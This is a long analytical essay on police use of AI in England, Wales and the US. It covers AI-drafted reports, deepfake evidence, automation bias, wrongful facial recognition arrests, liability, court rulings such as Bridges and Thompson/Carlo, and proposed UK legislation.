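A police report isn't usually evidence in itself, but officers use reports to refresh their memories before testifying, and lawyers use them to catch officers changing their accounts. Suppose AI drafts a report from body-worn video and writes that a suspect "reached towards his waistband". The officer doesn't remember this but leaves it in. A year later he reads the report before the trial and sincerely testifies that this happened. If nobody kept the draft, the defence can't tell whether the phrase came from him or from the software.

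Axon's Draft One, the tool in the New Hampshire trial, was designed not to keep its original drafts. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an Axon manager explained that the company didn't want to create disclosure problems for its customers. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police in 2024 that they would not accept reports written with AI.

Two states have since passed laws on police reports written with help from generative AI. Utah's 2025 law requires these reports to carry a notice that AI was used, and the officer must certify that he or she has checked the report. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, and to record who used the software and which footage it worked from. California's rule is much more useful to a defendant because a lawyer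 can compare the draft with the final report line by line, while a notice on every report soon becomes routine.

England and Wales has no equivalent law. Hertfordshire's practice of putting every version of a witness statement through disclosure has much the same effect, but comes from general disclosure duties and one force's decision. The stakes are also higher there because the drafts were of victims' statements. If the defence doesn't dispute a signed statement, the prosecution can read it to the court in place of live testimony.

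### Fake footage, and real footage called fake

Courts have always had to deal with forgeries, and they rarely rely on the footage alone. The person who filmed a clip can testify to that. Examiners can check the original file for details such as the type of phone and the time of recording, and compare the clip with phone records and footage from other cameras. In a British custody dispute reported in 2020, a mother produced a recording of the father making threats. His lawyers obtained the original file and showed that somebody had altered the recording to add words he never said.

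The same approach worked in California in September 2025, when a judge dismissed a civil case because the plaintiffs had submitted a fabricated video of a witness. The judge noticed the unnatural face and voice, and the file's data didn't match the phone the plaintiffs said they had used. The fake was crude, and a better one might have gone undetected.

Deepfake detection software is a poor substitute for this work. Nuria Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on deepfakes that circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of how well they separate real from fake, open-source detectors scored about half as high on video as they had on older test sets, and their scores fell nearly as much for audio and images. Commercial products did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

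Running a detector on everything would also raise the same base rate problem as scanning a crowd for a few wanted people. If 10 of 1,000 clips from the public are fake, a detector that is right 90% of the time will flag nine of the fakes and 99 genuine clips. Its results are better used as leads to help an examiner decide which files to look at first.

Manufacturers can mark genuine footage when the device records it or the owner downloads it. Ring has added a digital seal to downloaded clips since December 2025. Even trimming or brightening a clip breaks the seal, so a broken seal doesn't prove the footage is fake. Footage from most older cameras has no seal.

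The opposite risk, that a guilty person will dismiss a real recording as fake, may prove more common in criminal trials. Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron (2019) called this the "liar's dividend" because liars benefit when people know that convincing fakes exist. Tesla's lawyers made a similar argument in a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash, suggesting that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes. The judge rejected it, noting that it would let any famous person avoid responsibility for what they had said.

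The American rules committee has drafted a rule on alleged AI fakes but is holding it in reserve. A party claiming that an item is an AI fake would first have to produce evidence for the claim, and only then would the other side have to prove that the item was probably genuine. This would stop a defendant from casting doubt on a doorbell clip merely by saying that deepfakes exist. But a defendant who is the victim of a fake may need a forensic examiner to find that initial evidence and may be unable to pay for one.

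## Who answers when a tool is wrong?

Under section 88 of the Police Act 1996, chief officers in England and Wales are liable for unlawful conduct by their officers on duty, including a wrongful arrest of someone whom software suggested as a suspect. This determines who pays damages, but the mistake may have started with an investigator, a national body or a supplier, and the arrested person has few ways to hold most of them to account.

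### From the arresting officer to the supplier

An officer who makes an arrest must personally have reasonable grounds for suspicion. The House of Lords held in *O'Hara* (1996) that the officer may rely on what colleagues have said, but that an order from a superior is not enough. A face match passed on in a briefing can therefore help to justify an arrest by an officer who was not involved in the face search.

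Live facial recognition has the clearest line of supervision. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court judgment on the Met's policy, describes how an authorising officer approves each deployment in writing, a "Gold" commander takes strategic responsibility, and a "Silver" commander can stop the operation at any time. A search of a stored image may involve only the operator who runs it and the investigator who receives the name.

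Chief officers answer for the tools they choose, even if PoliceAI has tested them. This suits products that a force buys for itself. It suits the national face search less well, because the force that makes the arrest answers for a mistake even though the Home Office bought the software and the National Police Chiefs' Council has told forces which threshold to use.

Suppliers tend to pass responsibility back to the police. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) quotes the company whose software started the case of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent months in jail. The company called its product "one tool within a broader investigative process" and said trained police must corroborate the results. That is reasonable because the company knows nothing about the case, but it knows far more than the police about how its system fails. An arrested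 person has no contract with the company, and British product liability law covers injury and damaged property but not detention. A police force has more leverage because it can write error rates and compensation into its contract.

The National Physical Laboratory, as a tester, reports error rates at different thresholds but does not choose one for the police. According to the UK government, PoliceAI's director will answer to the College of Policing's chief executive and board, who answer to the Home Secretary. None of them answers directly to a person arrested because of a tool that PoliceAI recommended. Chief officers can't simply blame the supplier or the tester. Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, argues in *AI is coming to policing* that a force that can't explain its technology "won't find much comfort in a black box defense".

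### How often people catch the mistakes

Everyone in this chain relies on human review, but automation bias weakens it. Reviewers may accept a wrong suggestion or overlook something because the software didn't flag it.

David White and colleagues (2015) showed people lists of similar faces from the software that screened Australian passport applications and asked whether the applicant appeared in each list. Students got more than half of the adult faces wrong, and passport officers who used the system daily did no better. Specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better, so expertise can help, but daily use of the software doesn't seem to provide it.

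Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock (2023) ran five experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants first saw the answer of simulated software that was right more than 90% of the time. Its answers improved their scores, but they still did worse than the software alone. They often failed to correct its mistakes, even on pairs that most people got right unaided, and they overruled many of its correct answers.

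A second reviewer may not help if she knows what the first one decided. John Howard and colleagues (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how alike pairs of faces were, with some pairs already labelled as the same person or different people. The labels influenced the ratings whether the volunteers thought a computer or a person had supplied them.

Evidence from real police use is not much better, although officers may take more care than the volunteers in these experiments, who risked nothing by being wrong. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* says the Met invited Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of Essex University to observe its early trials of live cameras. Their 2019 report covers 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, 14 were the wrong person. Even if all 16 rejected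 matches were wrong, the officers caught only 16 of 30 known errors.

Facial recognition software now makes far fewer mistakes, but officers still seem to miss most of them. Holgate and Farbey record 12 false alerts in London between 1 January and 10 October 2025, and in four of these the person was not contacted. Officers' review therefore prevented contact in at most a third of cases, though 12 is a small number. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* argues that a human check is not enough on its own, because the software is often more accurate than people and goes wrong on the difficult cases.

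The evidence on text is less direct. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) studied 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. On a task designed so that the model would probably get it wrong, about 84% of the consultants working without AI reached the right answer, and those using it were 19 percentage points less likely to do so. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and an officer checking a draft statement has the advantage of having heard the witness, unlike a supervisor or prosecutor who reads it later. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with police officers.

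### Four cases in which the check failed

Detroit police investigated a 2018 theft from a watch shop by running a still from the shop's security video through facial recognition. Fortune (2024) reports that the software wrongly returned the driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. Detectives then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked him out, but she had seen only the same video, so her choice did not independently corroborate the match. Williams spent about 30 hours in jail. According to DailyAI, he held the still next to his face during questioning, and a detective eventually said that the computer must have got it wrong.

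Techdirt's *Detroit Man Secures $300,000 Payout For False Facial Recognition Arrest* reports that, in the 2024 settlement, the police agreed to pay Williams and to audit past cases in which a face match had led to an arrest or warrant. They also agreed not to arrest anyone on a match alone, or on a photo line-up generated from a match, as had happened to Williams.

Shaun Thompson's case went wrong later, when officers began to doubt the match but did not end the stop. In February 2024 live cameras near London Bridge matched him with his brother, who had allegedly assaulted Thompson and then breached his bail. The software's mistake was understandable. Despite doubting that Thompson was the man on the watchlist, officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. They let him go after checking his brother's police record and seeing a photograph of Thompson's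 passport on his phone. Thompson, who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of crime, says the experience left him angry and distressed. In December 2024 the Met agreed to pay him a sum not stated in the judgment, but he later lost a challenge to its revised policy.

The software may not have made a mistake at all in the case of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother. A woman had used a fake identity card at banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo searched for the face on the card, and their software returned Lipps's social media photograph. Somebody may have put Lipps's picture on the card, in which case the match was correct and useless, because the woman in the bank was someone else. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that Fargo detectives wrongly assumed their colleagues had also searched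 the surveillance pictures. **The failed step was finding out which picture had gone into the search.**

A Fargo detective requested a warrant, and a prosecutor and a judge approved it. Officers arrested Lipps in Tennessee on 14 July 2025, and she was in custody for 163 days. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) attributes part of the delay to alleged probation violations in Tennessee, while FindLaw attributes part of it to her attempt to contest extradition. Prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve, after bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time of the crime. By then she had lost her home and car. West Fargo detectives investigating a similar crime had decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone.

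The British case from 2026 involves the national face search. On 8 January police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton over a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. He offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but officers took him into custody and held him for almost ten hours. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Choudhury has a beard, while the man on CCTV was clean-shaven and looked about 18. His solicitor adds in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) that he lived more than 100 miles from Milton Keynes, had no convictions and was in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest.

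**The visual comparison failed, and then so did the enquiries that should have come before an arrest.** Thames Valley Police, who had requested Choudhury's arrest, denied that it was unlawful and said it was based on the investigating officers' own judgement that he matched the footage. If so, the check meant to catch the software's error supplied the grounds for the arrest. Choudhury said the officers who came to interview him told him they could tell he wasn't the suspect once they had compared the footage with his photograph.

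### What makes human review work

An officer adds little by comparing the faces again when facial recognition software is better at it than she is. She is more useful if she looks for independent information, such as where the person lives, how old the photograph is and whether he has an alibi. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police detained her for 11 hours over a carjacking. The suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant, which an officer could have noticed without any skill in matching faces.

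Reviewers also need to be independent of each other. Suppose two reviewers each accept 40% of wrong matches. If they judge independently, 16% get past both, but if the second knows the first's decision and goes along with it, 40% do. A force could therefore show the second reviewer the pictures without the score or the first reviewer's opinion.

Inspectors found that some investigators were making too few enquiries. Bot Mutiny reports that in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a search result that they acted inappropriately. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes a more serious version of this problem in Florida, where police treated lists of possible matches as sufficient grounds for arrest.

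Review also takes time. Officers beside a live camera may have only seconds before the person walks away, so they can make only a rough check at first and do the rest by talking politely to the person. Investigators using stored images usually have days or weeks. In the Lipps and Choudhury cases, a phone call to a bank or an employer would probably have been enough of a check.

Officers also need the authority to refuse a match, and it has to be safe for them to use it. Under the Met's current policy, an alert alone does not justify an arrest, search or detention, but there is a "general expectation" that officers will approach the person, subject to their own assessment of the match. An officer may have to explain letting a wanted man walk past, but probably not stopping the wrong person for five minutes. Supervisors could reduce the pressure to stop people by treating a reasoned refusal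 as a normal result.

Finally, forces need to record **overrides**, the cases where a reviewer rejects the software's match. If reviewers accept every match, a supervisor can't tell whether the software is always right or the reviewers aren't checking. Forces could test this by adding known wrong matches to the queue, as airports test security staff by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. If reviewers accepted 10 of 50 wrong matches, their true error rate on such matches would probably be between 11% and 33%, which is precise enough to show a serious problem.

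Records should also cover cases where the reviewer overrules the software to accuse someone. In South Wales, an operator searched for a suspected stalker and identified a Black man as a possible match. The software had ranked him 32nd, with a score of 37.3%, far below the 70% that counts as reasonable. *Mirren settles unlawful arrest claim against the Chief Constable*, published by One Pump Court, the chambers of a barrister who worked on his case, reports that police searched his home, downloaded data from his devices and held him for about 13 hours. His solicitor asked to see the suspect's picture and knew at once that it showed somebody else. Automation bias does not explain this error, because the software's low score was right and the operator disregarded it.

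### How an affected person finds out

Redress usually depends on someone learning that the police used the tool. In a live operation, the cameras, vans and signs make that fairly obvious. A retrospective search may have no visible signs, and the innocent people on its list of candidates will probably never know they were on it. The suspect's solicitor can't ask about the search either if she doesn't know it happened. Forces could largely solve her problem by putting the search reference on the custody record and giving it to her and the suspect.

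A complaint goes first to the force, although the complainant can usually ask an outside body to review the outcome. In response to Choudhury's complaint, the force admitted that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". But the officer handling the complaint saw no need to raise it as a lesson for the whole organisation, because a strategic review was already under way. That makes the force less likely to notice a second case like his.

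Data protection law gives people a right to ask what a force holds about them, and the force normally has a month to reply. It can withhold material that would prejudice an investigation, and its reply won't include searches that nobody logged. Under the Met's policy, live footage is normally deleted within 31 days and watchlists within 24 hours. This protects everyone who walked past, but it leaves little time for someone who wants to challenge a stop to request the records.

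Correcting a record can matter as much as finding it. Choudhury now has a second custody photograph and fears it will lead to more false matches. He sometimes needs security clearance for work and has to explain his arrests. Inspectors found that police had kept custody images they should have deleted, so winning a complaint may not remove the risk of another false match.

**A civil claim** is the strongest remedy. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* lists Choudhury's claims as false imprisonment and breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law. In a false imprisonment claim, the police must justify the detention, and the claimant need not prove carelessness. An innocent claimant can still lose if the officer had reasonable suspicion and reasonably thought an arrest necessary. The Court of Appeal held in 1988 that officers need not make every obvious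 enquiry before an arrest.

Late discovery can also defeat a claim. People generally have six years to sue for false imprisonment, but one year for a human rights claim and six months for discrimination, unless a court allows longer. Someone who learns about the face search 18 months after an arrest may therefore be in time to sue for false imprisonment but too late to claim discrimination.

American claims can bring larger payments. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports a $200,000 settlement for Randal Reid, who spent nearly a week in jail. But a city is liable under federal civil rights law only if its own policy, or a failure such as poor training, caused the violation. That is probably why Lipps's $10 million lawsuit, filed in September 2026, alleges that Fargo failed to train and supervise its officers. According to FindLaw, it is harder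 to say who is liable because a prosecutor and a judge approved the warrant. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city denies all her allegations and wants the case dismissed for good.

Lipps's case changed police practice, but only after she spoke out. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) describes a temporary order that requires a commander to approve each search and track every submission, and bars officers from using other local departments' software. Her lawyers said in a statement published by KFGO that none of this would have happened if she had not come forward. The police chief apologised for the damage to public trust but did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open.

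Disclosure in a criminal case helps only people charged with a crime, and most of the useful disclosure comes late. Police never charged Choudhury or arrested Thompson, so neither had a trial at which to ask for the search records. Starkey (2026) reports in *Police slammed for 'Orwellian overreach'* that officers arrested Colin McMahon beside a facial recognition van in London in October 2025 over a £300 theft from Ikea eight months earlier. At his trial, magistrates acquitted him after hearing that he had been running an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting ten miles away at the time of the theft.

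McMahon's arrest also suggests that official error counts are too low. He seems to have been on the watchlist because police had wrongly identified him from CCTV as the thief, probably with the help of a retrospective search. If so, the live system correctly matched him to its list, and the Met would not count the alert as false. The force replied that such matches are only leads, and it updated its policy on retrospective searches in March 2026.

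Counts of wrongful arrests have the same weakness, because they can include only people who found out what had happened. The Federation of American Scientists found at least nine documented American cases by March 2026, and FindLaw puts the number at a dozen or more. In November 2025, British police chiefs still had no record of any wrongful arrests from national searches. South Wales Police accepted the settlement offer that same month, although its search may have run on a separate system.

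### Answering for a tool the police did not use

Sampson argues that the police should also expect to answer for not using AI where it offers an "available and legitimate tactical option" to prevent or solve crime. He is a non-executive director of Facewatch, which sells facial recognition to shops, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Someone stabbed by an undetected robber suffers at least as much as someone wrongly arrested, but has no custody record to cite.

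The Metropolitan Police's *Violent offender jailed for eight years after Live Facial Recognition stop* describes a robber who had stabbed a man and left him with life-changing injuries. Police had wanted him since January 2025, and a camera in Stratford picked him out that April. He had false identity documents and distorted his voice, so an ordinary stop might well have failed. The Met says he might otherwise have remained at large. Sir Mark Rowley, the Commissioner, claims more broadly in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that the cameras are removing thousands of dangerous and wanted offenders from London's streets.

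The law already holds police responsible for some failures to act. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld damages for two women attacked by the taxi driver John Worboys, because the Met's serious failures in investigating him had breached their human rights. If detectives had a clear picture of a serial rapist and never ran a facial recognition search, a court might one day treat that as a similar failure.

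It would be much harder to blame a force for not sending out a facial recognition van. Suppose a wanted man has a 1% chance of walking past the chosen spot on any given day, and a force could have run 20 operations there before he attacked someone. He would have had about an 18% chance of passing the cameras at least once, and about a 16% chance of triggering an alert if they recognise 89% of wanted people. So the van would probably have made no difference, and its officers might have found him sooner by visiting his known addresses. Thames Valley Police had scanned about 100,000 faces and made six arrests as a result when Wilding and Booth reported on the Choudhury case.

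A duty to use a tool would therefore be fair only with evidence that it finds people whom ordinary police work would miss, often enough to justify the officers' time and the wrongful stops. In each case, police would also need to record which image they had, whether it was good enough to search, and why they decided not to search it. The same record would help Choudhury find out why police did run a search.

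## What does the law allow, and what is changing?

No Act of Parliament sets out when police in England and Wales may scan a crowd for wanted people or run a stranger's photograph through a database. Officers rely on their general powers, and several broader laws limit how they use them. The High Court accepted this arrangement for the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition cameras in April 2026, but in November ministers promised a specific law.

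### The existing patchwork

The power to use these tools comes from the common law, which judges have built up case by case. It gives constables a duty to prevent and detect crime and lets them take reasonable steps to do so, including photographing people in public and keeping records about them. Officers need a statute only for acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as entering a home or taking fingerprints by force. A camera can measure a face without touching anyone, so police have so far been able to use facial recognition under the common law. Critics object that a face template identifies a person much as a fingerprint does.

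Four Acts restrict what police do with that power:

- The Human Rights Act 1998 protects private life, free expression and peaceful assembly, which are Articles 8, 10 and 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Police may interfere with these rights only under rules clear enough for people to foresee how they will work, and only in proportion to a legitimate aim.
- The Data Protection Act 2018 treats face templates as sensitive data. Police must show that using them is strictly necessary, keep a written policy, and assess the risks to people before they start.
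- The Equality Act 2010 obliges public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. This public sector equality duty governs how a force reaches a decision, not what it decides.
- The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 created the Surveillance Camera Code, which police and councils must take into account when they use cameras or number-plate readers. Nobody can sue over a breach of the code alone, though a court can consider it. Shops and homeowners with doorbells do not have to follow it.

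The Home Office calls the result "a vast patchwork system". That is fairer than "legal vacuum", the description in Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026), because South Wales Police lost a case in 2020 under the first three of these Acts. None of the four Acts mentions facial recognition, and no statute deals specifically with software that scores people by their risk of offending.

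In 2012, Parliament set rules for when police must delete the DNA and fingerprints of people who are never convicted, but it set none for their custody photographs. The High Court ruled that year that the Met's practice of keeping these photographs was unlawful. In 2017, the Home Office responded with a policy that lets unconvicted people ask for deletion, so an innocent person's photograph usually stays in the database unless they know to ask. Alvi Choudhury's photograph was there because of an earlier wrongful arrest.

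### The Bridges judgment

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face twice, on a shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist. His legal challenge failed in the High Court in 2019, but the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds in August 2020.

Bridges won on the most important ground, which was whether the rules were clear enough to satisfy Article 8. The judges found that the force's policies did not properly set out who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could go, and left too much to the judgement of individual officers. One watchlist category covered people about whom the police wanted intelligence, which could include almost anybody.

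Bridges lost on proportionality. He argued that the High Court should have weighed the intrusion on everybody the cameras scanned, rather than on him alone. The Court of Appeal held that the effect on each passer-by was negligible and did not carry more weight because many others experienced it too. On that reasoning, scanning three million people is no harder to justify than scanning 3,000. This is the weakest part of the judgment, because the main worry about mass scanning is its effect on how a whole population behaves, and a court that considers one person at a time will miss that effect. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights took a stricter view of Russian police who had used facial recognition to find a peaceful protester on the Moscow metro, though that case involved a search for one particular man.

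He won on the data protection impact assessment because the force had assumed that the deployments did not breach Article 8, and so had not dealt with the risks of giving officers such wide discretion. He lost on whether the force had an adequate policy document under the 2018 Act, because both deployments took place before the Act came into force.

Bridges also won on the last ground, the equality duty. South Wales Police had breached the duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Nobody had to prove that it was biased. The supplier would not disclose, for commercial reasons, what faces it had trained the software on, but the judges said this did not excuse the force.

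The court did not ban live facial recognition. South Wales Police could comply by writing a tighter policy and testing the software, and it later resumed using the cameras. The judgment covered only live cameras. Police also run hundreds of thousands of searches of stored images a year, but no court seems to have examined these in the same detail. Choudhury's claim could produce the first detailed ruling on them if it reaches trial.

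### Thompson and Carlo against the Met

Shaun Thompson, whom live cameras had confused with his brother, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought the second major case. They argued that the Met's September 2024 policy had the same fault as the South Wales one. The High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) records that the judges unanimously dismissed the claim on 21 April.

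The policy allows the Met to use live facial recognition in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, in protective security operations such as at major events, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person is likely to be at a particular place. It also sets criteria for who can go on a watchlist and requires senior authorisation and a written assessment of proportionality, including any chilling effect on protest. The judges decided that these limits together resolved the two questions on which South Wales Police had failed.

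Much of the argument was about hotspots, which the policy lets police identify from crime data, intelligence and "operational experience". The claimants said "operational experience" was too vague, but the judges read it as the experience of the force as a whole, applied alongside data, and not an individual officer's hunch. They also rejected the claim that the Met could put cameras wherever crowds gather, because the number of passers-by is not one of the policy's criteria.

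The claimants brought a narrow challenge. They accepted that police have the power to use the technology, and they did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the Met had breached the equality duty. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this framing left significant questions unanswered.

The judges held that a policy's breadth does not determine whether it is clear enough. Suppose a force decided to put cameras on every high street, every day, to look for everyone with an unpaid fine. That policy would be extremely broad, but it would also be clear and leave officers almost no room for arbitrary decisions. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* says its expert evidence showed that hotspots could cover the vast majority of London. Even if so, the evidence did not bear on the question the claimants had put to the court, and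 the judges refused to admit it. It would have mattered much more in a challenge to proportionality, though the reasoning in Bridges would have been an obstacle.

The challenge raised race in the same limited way. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* quotes the judges as saying that the risk of discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted". A future claimant could argue the point more fully, using published tests of how error rates differ between groups. The ruling also leaves other forces' policies open to challenge. The judges did not decide whether Thompson's stop was lawful, because officers stopped him nearly seven months before the Met adopted the policy.

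The case still led the Met to change its policy. According to Big Brother Watch, the Met reviewed the policy after the claim began and accepted that parts of it could be read as permissive. It removed broad watchlist categories for victims, people at risk of harm and associates of people already on the list.

Thompson is seeking to appeal, and Big Brother Watch is raising money for the appeal. No court seems to have ruled on it as of early December 2026.

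### What ministers proposed in November

Ministers consulted the public from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) promised a response within 12 weeks, but it came on 4 November, about six months late. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the department received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 emails, and said it did not treat them as representative of public opinion.

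In the Home Office's response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), ministers say they intend to give police and other public bodies specific powers to use these technologies, with obligations attached. EconoTimes reports that the framework would cover law enforcement and some safeguarding work in England and Wales. The framework has four main parts.

The first is an independent oversight body, which would absorb and expand existing oversight roles. It would advise on standards, monitor compliance and make recommendations to ministers. In extreme cases it could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using a technology. The Information Commissioner can already order a force to stop processing personal data unlawfully, so the new body would mainly add specialist staff and a remit wider than data protection. The Commissioner's office told the consultation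 that data protection law must remain central, so the two regulators will have to agree who acts first.

Police would also have to use technology that has been independently tested for bias by age, gender and race. Bridges already requires forces to take reasonable steps to check for bias, but the new requirement would make testing compulsory and prevent forces from doing it alone. Its value depends on details that ministers have not given. The old national search returned false matches far more often for Black women than for white men at one threshold but returned none at another, so the technology needs to pass at the threshold police use.

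The third part is a requirement that police use of facial recognition be "intelligence led and proportionate". The Home Office says this means using the technology only when officers believe wanted people "could be present in an area". The effect will depend on how Parliament words the requirement. Wanted people could be present in any busy town centre, so a test of "could" would allow the Croydon cameras and most van deployments. The Met's policy uses "likely" for operations based on specific intelligence. If the law required "likely" for every deployment, a force would need information about particular people, and a high crime rate would not be enough.

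Finally, a statutory code of practice would bind the police, and a separate code would cover businesses that use facial recognition against crime. Page, in *Two cameras, two rules*, had argued for consistent standards for both. Two codes could achieve that, but if the business code were looser, a shop could scan its customers for people the police may not put on a watchlist, and call an officer when one came in.

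### What the Commissioner says is missing

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists what the plan leaves out. He asks which safeguards will be in the Act and which in the code, how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, and who will decide whether a technology works and is acceptable. He also asks what meaningful oversight will look like, where national standards will come from, how the rules will be enforced on businesses, and whether the new body will have enough money.

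The division between Act and code matters most, because ministers can usually change a code far more easily than an Act. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, sensibly suggests that Parliament should set the general rules, the oversight body and the key safeguards in an Act, and that secondary legislation should add detailed rules for particular uses. Ministers could then add a new tool without a new Act. But if secondary legislation also lists the people whom police may look for, a later government could lengthen that list with little debate.

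Webster has also watched live deployments and seen that practice differs between forces. He expects facial recognition to move into body-worn cameras and drones, and wants Parliament to be able to extend the framework to cover new technology.

Ministers plan to legislate through the Police Reform Bill, which had not reached Parliament when Webster wrote and does not seem to have been published since. The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a separate law, received Royal Assent on 29 April after 14 months in Parliament. If the Police Reform Bill arrived in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, it would become law around March 2028, and the code would take longer. Most of the 40 new vans will probably be in use by then. The Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology on 25 November, so MPs may have evidence from it when they debate the Bill.

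### What each side would allow

Most respondents to the consultation want a law, but they disagree about what it should permit. Police leaders and the technology industry want clear powers. The director of PoliceAI welcomed a framework that lets forces adopt facial recognition "consistently, responsibly", and techUK, the industry's trade body, supports clear and consistent regulation. They have good reason to want clarity, because a force that buys facial recognition vans under an uncertain law risks losing a court challenge like Bridges.

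Civil liberties groups want stricter legal limits. Liberty, whose lawyers acted for Bridges, published *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). Liberty has called for a closed list of permitted purposes, including finding missing people and trafficking victims, preventing an imminent threat to life and searching for suspects in serious crimes, with independent sign-off before each use. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) criticises the spread of facial recognition without specific legislation. The group wants police to use it only in the most serious cases.

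JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants a law based on what a tool does rather than how it works. It would cover any tool that identifies, classifies, monitors or profiles people for law enforcement, whether the police or the tax and benefits authorities use it. That would include software that scores offenders by risk, which the government's phrase "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies" does not clearly cover. JUSTICE would also pause the roll-out of the vans. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* goes furthest, proposing a broad prohibition with exceptions only where an independent body approves them.

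A hypothetical deployment illustrates the differences. A police force wants to park a facial recognition van in a shopping street on a Saturday. Its data shows that the street is a crime hotspot, but it has no information that any particular person will be there. It expects to scan 20,000 faces against a watchlist of 1,000 people. On the watchlist, 60 people are suspects in serious violent or sexual crimes, 10 are missing and at risk, 700 are wanted for lesser offences or for missing court, and 230 are not wanted but are under court orders or on the sex offenders register.

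| Rules | Could the van go out? | Who could be on the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Met policy under present law | Yes, with a senior officer's approval | Probably all 1,000 |
| November proposals | Probably, if "could be present" is the test | Not yet decided |
| Police and industry | Yes, under one national standard | Probably all 1,000 |
| Gikay | Yes, if someone at the right level approves it | Depends on the detailed rules |
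| Liberty | Only with independent approval | About 70 |
| Big Brother Watch | Only for the most serious cases | At most about 70 |
| JUSTICE | Not during the pause it wants | Depends on the law that follows |
| Statewatch | No, unless an independent body makes an exception | Only those the exception covers |

At the rates in the National Physical Laboratory's latest test, cutting the list from 1,000 people to 70 would also reduce false alerts from about one in every five such Saturdays to about one in every 70. But the van would still scan all 20,000 people, so a shorter list would do little for anyone who objects to the scanning itself unless the van also went out less often.

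A shorter watchlist would also miss some people who are breaching court orders. In Denmark Hill in 2025, cameras found a registered sex offender with a six-year-old girl, in breach of a court order. Police were not looking for him over a crime, so a list limited to suspects and missing people would have left him out. The Home Office reports that police at this year's Notting Hill Carnival stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaches. The other 79 were apparently obeying the rules. It is hard to judge whether those stops were worthwhile, given that courts have already restricted these people, and Parliament ought to decide the question in the Act. A reasonable compromise would include people whose court orders ban them from places or contacts that a camera could reveal, and leave out those who only have to notify the police of an address.

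### The European Union

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its bans, two of which directly affect policing, have applied since 2 February 2025. The Act doesn't bind British police forces, but it is the most developed alternative to what ministers propose.

Police may not use AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or personality traits. They can still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban generally does not cover software that predicts where crime will happen.

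The word "solely" greatly narrows the ban. A program that scored every teenager in a district from their address and family background would break it. A program that ranks convicted burglars by their records might not, because a conviction is a verifiable fact and an officer makes the final decision. Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence would be a harder case, since it relied partly on whether someone had been arrested with a person who was later killed. A police force could also try to avoid the ban by having a person sign off on each score, which is a weak safeguard if that person usually agrees with the software.

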